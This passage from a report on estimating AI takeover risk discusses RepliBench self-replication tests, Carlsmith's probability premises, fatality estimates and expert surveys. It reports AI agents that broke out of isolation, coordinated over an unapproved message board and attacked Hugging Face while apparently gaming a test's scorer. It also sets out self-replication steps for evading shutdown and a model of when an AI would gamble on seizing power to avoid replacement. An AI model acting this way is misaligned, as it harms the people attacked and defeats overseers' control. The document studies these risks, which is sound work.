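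About 5 percent of the people with AI (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without (roughly five), so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

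The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it couldn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had doubled the share who finished, about ten people in that group would have succeeded instead of five, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Among 3 million people, though, doubling the number who succeed would be a very large change.

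The trial's models are also more than a year old. Anthropic later judged, on different evidence, that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, the model can give specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. Saving experts time doesn't show that a novice can do the hands-on work. A similar trial with 2026 models would be the best way to find out, and would inform N in the proliferation formula more directly than any written test.

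Neither result is evidence about takeover, because a pathogen gives its owner no way to govern the survivors.

### Tests of self-replication

A misaligned AI that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to switch off. AISI tested the parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups published in April 2025. The tasks cover getting money and computers, obtaining a model's files, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

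Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models, scoring above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. AISI concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet. The models did well at many separate steps but struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running for a long time.

The scores overstate what the models could do, because a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. A model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would be credited with solving the task about half the time. In a real escape, one of the failed attempts would probably alert someone.

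The results are also out of date. When Otto announced TakeOverBench in January 2026, he complained that nobody had run RepliBench on newer models for almost a year. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about one hour, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Keeping a copy running is a long task, so a longer time horizon should help most with that.

Passing every task in RepliBench would show that an AI could survive outside its developer's control. But a copy on rented computers would still depend on people for electricity and repairs, and it would be a long way from controlling anyone.

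### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, some of them worked together on an attack nobody had asked for, breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said that Astra wasn't among them. METR investigated and published its account in August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

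Hundreds of agents worked together at Hugging Face without human direction, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI would cooperate. A developer that relies on separate copies to check one another should therefore test whether they stay separate.

But about 500 agents didn't join. The earlier example of 100 robots assumed that identical copies would all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. The agents' behaviour was more mixed, perhaps because they had different tasks or saw different messages. Unless some of them actively resisted, this is only slightly reassuring, because 58 percent of an army's robots would be more than enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

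The agents' motive gives much less support to fears of takeover. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. They apparently aimed to do well on the test rather than to gain money, computers or influence for later. An agent with that goal would have no reason to hold on to Hugging Face's systems once it had its score.

An agent that wanted power would break into systems and recruit other agents, and so would one that only wanted a higher test score, so investigators can't tell them apart from the attack alone. Investigators would need to check whether agents keep their access after the test ends and whether they collect resources that wouldn't improve their score.

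## Turning the measures into probabilities and expected losses

METR could establish what the agents did at Hugging Face more easily than why they did it. An estimate of takeover risk has to cover both what an actor can do and whether it would choose to do it. For a single actor, the estimate multiplies three probabilities by a loss:

expected loss = chance of becoming able to take over × chance of trying, if able × chance of succeeding, if it tries × loss if it succeeds

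Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of becoming able to take over, a 20 percent chance of trying if it can, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. Multiplying these gives a 3 percent chance of a takeover. If a takeover would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is 123 million deaths.

The four measures mostly help estimate the chances that an actor is able to take over and that it succeeds. Destructive capacity also affects how many people would die. None of the measures shows whether the actor would try. If thousands of people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them tries depends on how many there are and how likely each is to try.

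### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the probability that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what they could gain from power over people.

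Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the work |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training might remove most of the problem, and testing might reveal the rest |
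| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would come first, and people might respond to them |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People might still stop it after the first trillion dollars of damage |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

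Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, but his note on the change gives only the new total. Raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each and the last to 100 percent would give about 13 percent, so modest changes to the premises would have been enough.

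He calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith's total also isn't quite the probability of a takeover. It includes cases where many AI systems separately take power from people and none of them ends up in charge, but it leaves out coups by people whose AI obeys them. An estimate covering every kind of takeover would have to add those coups.

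### When an AI would try

Carlsmith later decided that he had been too vague about why an AI would seek power. Many writers appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. But a person who would find $10 million useful doesn't necessarily rob a bank. A simple version of Carlsmith's later comparison between an AI's rogue and non-rogue options uses five quantities:

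- q, the chance of success as the AI sees it
- A, how much it values the power it would gain
- I, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed
- F, how bad failure would be for it
- B, the value of its best alternative

The AI tries to take power if

q × (A − I) − (1 − q) × F > B

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values her present life at 50, the money with a life in hiding at 100, lying and stealing at −20, and getting caught at −100. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 100, or −10, which is less than 50, so she stays in her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 83 percent. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 0, 56 percent would be enough.

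An AI's chance of trying therefore depends on its chance of succeeding, and an estimate that treats them as separate can be far off. Suppose a developer doesn't know what its AI wants, and thinks the AI is equally likely to need a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of success before it would try. If a takeover would succeed 90 percent of the time, the AI is certain to try, and the risk of takeover is 90 percent. If better security cuts the chance of success to 60 percent, there is a two-thirds chance that the AI tries, and the risk falls to 40 percent. If security cuts the chance of success to 30 percent, a third of its original level, there is a one-third chance that the AI tries, and the risk falls to 10 percent, a ninth of its original level.

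Developers could also raise B, for instance by giving an AI some of what it wants. But B may be very low for an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, so it might gamble on a small chance of success.

The decision depends on the AI's own estimate of q, so an estimate of expected deaths should include failed attempts by overconfident AIs.

Other AI systems could help restrain a very powerful one, but they might instead join it or go rogue separately. As with the army of identical robots, if the systems are copies of the same model, whether one misbehaves isn't independent of whether the others do.

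### Deaths or lost control

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, and a 1 percent chance of a permanent takeover that kills no one. The pandemic's expected toll is 82 million deaths and the takeover's is zero. But the takeover would deprive all 8.2 billion people of any say in how the world is run, so the expected number of people who lose that say is also 82 million.

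Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore rank the takeover higher only if losing control permanently is worse for a person than dying. Few people would say that it is. The ranking can change if future generations count, because a permanent regime would also rule everyone born later. About 130 million people are born each year. In the regime's first century, roughly 13 billion more people would live under it, and the takeover would be the greater loss if losing control were at least 39 percent as bad as dying. Over a thousand years, 6 percent would be enough. (This ignores the descendants that the pandemic's victims would have had.)

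The harm from losing control depends on the ruler. People under a kind and competent ruler might lose little besides the ability to remove their ruler. Carlsmith's last premise concerns the same issue for AI. He gives it a 95 percent probability because he doubts that intelligent systems will come to share good goals just because those goals are right. He also says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

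### How many people an AI takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25 percent. He counts some changes to a person's mind without consent as deaths. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

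Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

- **Industrial growth.** An AI that expanded its industry without limit might boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials. He gives this a 25 percent chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might make an attempt more likely to succeed, or help the AI stay in power. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.
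- **A wish to kill people or change them drastically.** He gives this an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

He expects survivors mainly because a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. He thinks doing so would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even an AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore spare them. He thinks an AI would have at least this much reason to spare people about 85 percent of the time, either because it cared a little itself or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it. In about a fifth of those cases the small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was in a hurry or was competing with other AIs. This leaves roughly a 70 percent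 chance that people survive the industrial growth for this reason.

A reader of the notes accepts the logic but thinks the probability that the AI would have any reason to spare people is no more than 10 to 15 percent. He argues that developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have been able to prevent the takeover. An AI that had only half learned to care might prefer simulated people who constantly praised it. If this probability is lowered from 85 percent to 12 percent and nothing else changes, the chance that people survive for this reason falls from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. The disagreement about whether most people would die is therefore largely about this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

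A weaker AI might kill more people during the takeover than a stronger one, because survivors would pose a greater threat to it. It might also need human workers for years. Together, these reasons explain how Clymer's U3 can kill 97 percent of humanity but keep the rest alive.

If the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent, Greenblatt's figure implies about 410 million expected deaths, five times as many as in the pandemic example. Greenblatt thinks it makes little practical difference whether an AI takeover would kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent. In either case humanity would lose control, and he thinks the long-term future would probably be much worse.

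### What surveys have found

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

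The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 100 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14.5 percent. The mean is the better input for an expected loss if every respondent deserves equal weight, but a few people who are sure of disaster can then determine most of the result.

The survey's wording also affected the answers, with between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers giving at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their answers about timing were even less consistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median dates for machines that could do people's work and for the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart.

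More than two years later, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60 percent range to a similar question. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most, so the difference doesn't show that general opinion has changed.

A newer expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead estimates the chance that each risk will cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe if current trends continued. Even with practical countermeasures, they put five risks above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

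These numbers are less alarming than they look next to the researchers' 5 percent, because $100 billion is a low threshold. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent or more. The risks surely overlap, but a figure that high makes more sense for a catastrophe the size of Katrina than for one the size of a world war. A bloodless seizure of power might not count as a catastrophe by this measure.

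| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, over two years later | Nearly the same question | Median 40–60% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030, for each risk | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question, and the typical answer was about 10 percent. Models learn from what people write, so their answers mostly reflect how people write about the danger and are not 241 independent opinions.

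Well-known individuals disagree even more than the survey respondents. Grey and Segerie list estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that "doom" means extinction to some of these people and permanent disempowerment to others. Some estimates are also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought a slowdown or regulation was 50 percent likely and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 percent.

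### Why specialists and generalists disagree

In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
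| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous but tempting systems were twice as likely as Carlsmith did, so they weren't sceptical about AI progress. Multiplying the top three rows gives 42 percent for them and 21 percent for him. Multiplying the next three rows gives 0.5 percent for them and 25 percent for him, so they mostly disagreed with him about whether people would respond in time and how bad it would be if they didn't. The last premise is a judgement about what makes a future good, and a record of predicting elections and wars is little help in making it.

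Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust for the details. This method works well for events over the next year or two, where they can learn from their mistakes. It has had little testing on events decades away, which is one reason Carlsmith didn't lower his estimate much after their review. He also said their written arguments had done little to change his mind.

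Specialists know more about AI, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in AI safety. Carlsmith admits that this applies to him and to most of the people he discusses the subject with. Specialists also don't all agree. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical person at Anthropic.

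In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed significantly about extinction risks after debating them. This isn't surprising if they differ mainly in their starting points, because most of the arguments are about details.

The superforecasters' answers are also more than three years old. New answers from the same people, given after the hacking incidents and pauses of 2026, would be more useful.

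### Objections to multiplying guesses

Splitting an estimate into steps can make it too low, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 percent will give a ten-step argument at most about a 35 percent chance, even if every step is sure to happen. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. For example, a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI has probably ignored many smaller warnings, so someone who pictures today's governments responding to the damage may be too optimistic.

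Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this proves little, because he was already used to his first answer. He also points out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report analyzes how a catastrophe might happen instead of how humanity might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If safety requires five achievements, each 80 percent likely, the chance of all five is only 33 percent. One reviewer who reasoned this way put the risk at 77 percent or more.

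Both ways of dividing the problem should give the same answer, because the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100 percent. If someone gets 5 percent one way and 67 percent the other, at least one set of guesses is wrong. Doing the calculation both ways can therefore reveal an error, though it doesn't show which set to change.

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave overall. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because multiplying a group's typical answers to each question doesn't necessarily give its typical overall answer.

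### Overlapping paths

Adding up the risks from different actors can count the same event twice, for example when a general's coup ends with his AI systems in power. One takeover can also prevent another. Suppose a coup has a 10 percent chance of giving someone permanent control, and misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over if that doesn't happen. The total risk of takeover is then 19 percent, rather than the 20 percent you get by adding the two.

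One answer is to list the outcomes so that each possible future appears exactly once. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, attempts this. It estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is about 12 percent, and that half of this, about 6 percent, comes from losing control of an AI. The superforecasters also gave a 6 percent chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if AGI arrives by 2070, but their forecast ran to 2200. The agreement is weak evidence that 6 percent is right, since both figures are guesses.

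### The missing base rate

There are no past takeovers to count, so an estimate has no obvious frequency to start from. The result depends heavily on what AI is compared to. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, tools that people can and should keep under control. No such tool has ever seized power. Others compare AI to a new and more intelligent species and point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Humans will also be able to shape the systems they build, which chimpanzees couldn't do with humans.

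Carlsmith admits that his argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and that forecasts of that kind are usually wrong. But a government that decides how much to spend on preventing a takeover acts as if it had some probability in mind, even if nobody writes it down. Written numbers at least show where people disagree, as they did with the superforecasters.

Some parts of an estimate can be based on past data, such as how often coups and nuclear threats have succeeded and how often AI agents exceed their instructions in tests. No such data exist for other parts, such as whether an AI would care slightly about people, so any total that includes them depends on the values someone chose for them, as the shares in Sytsma's simulations do.
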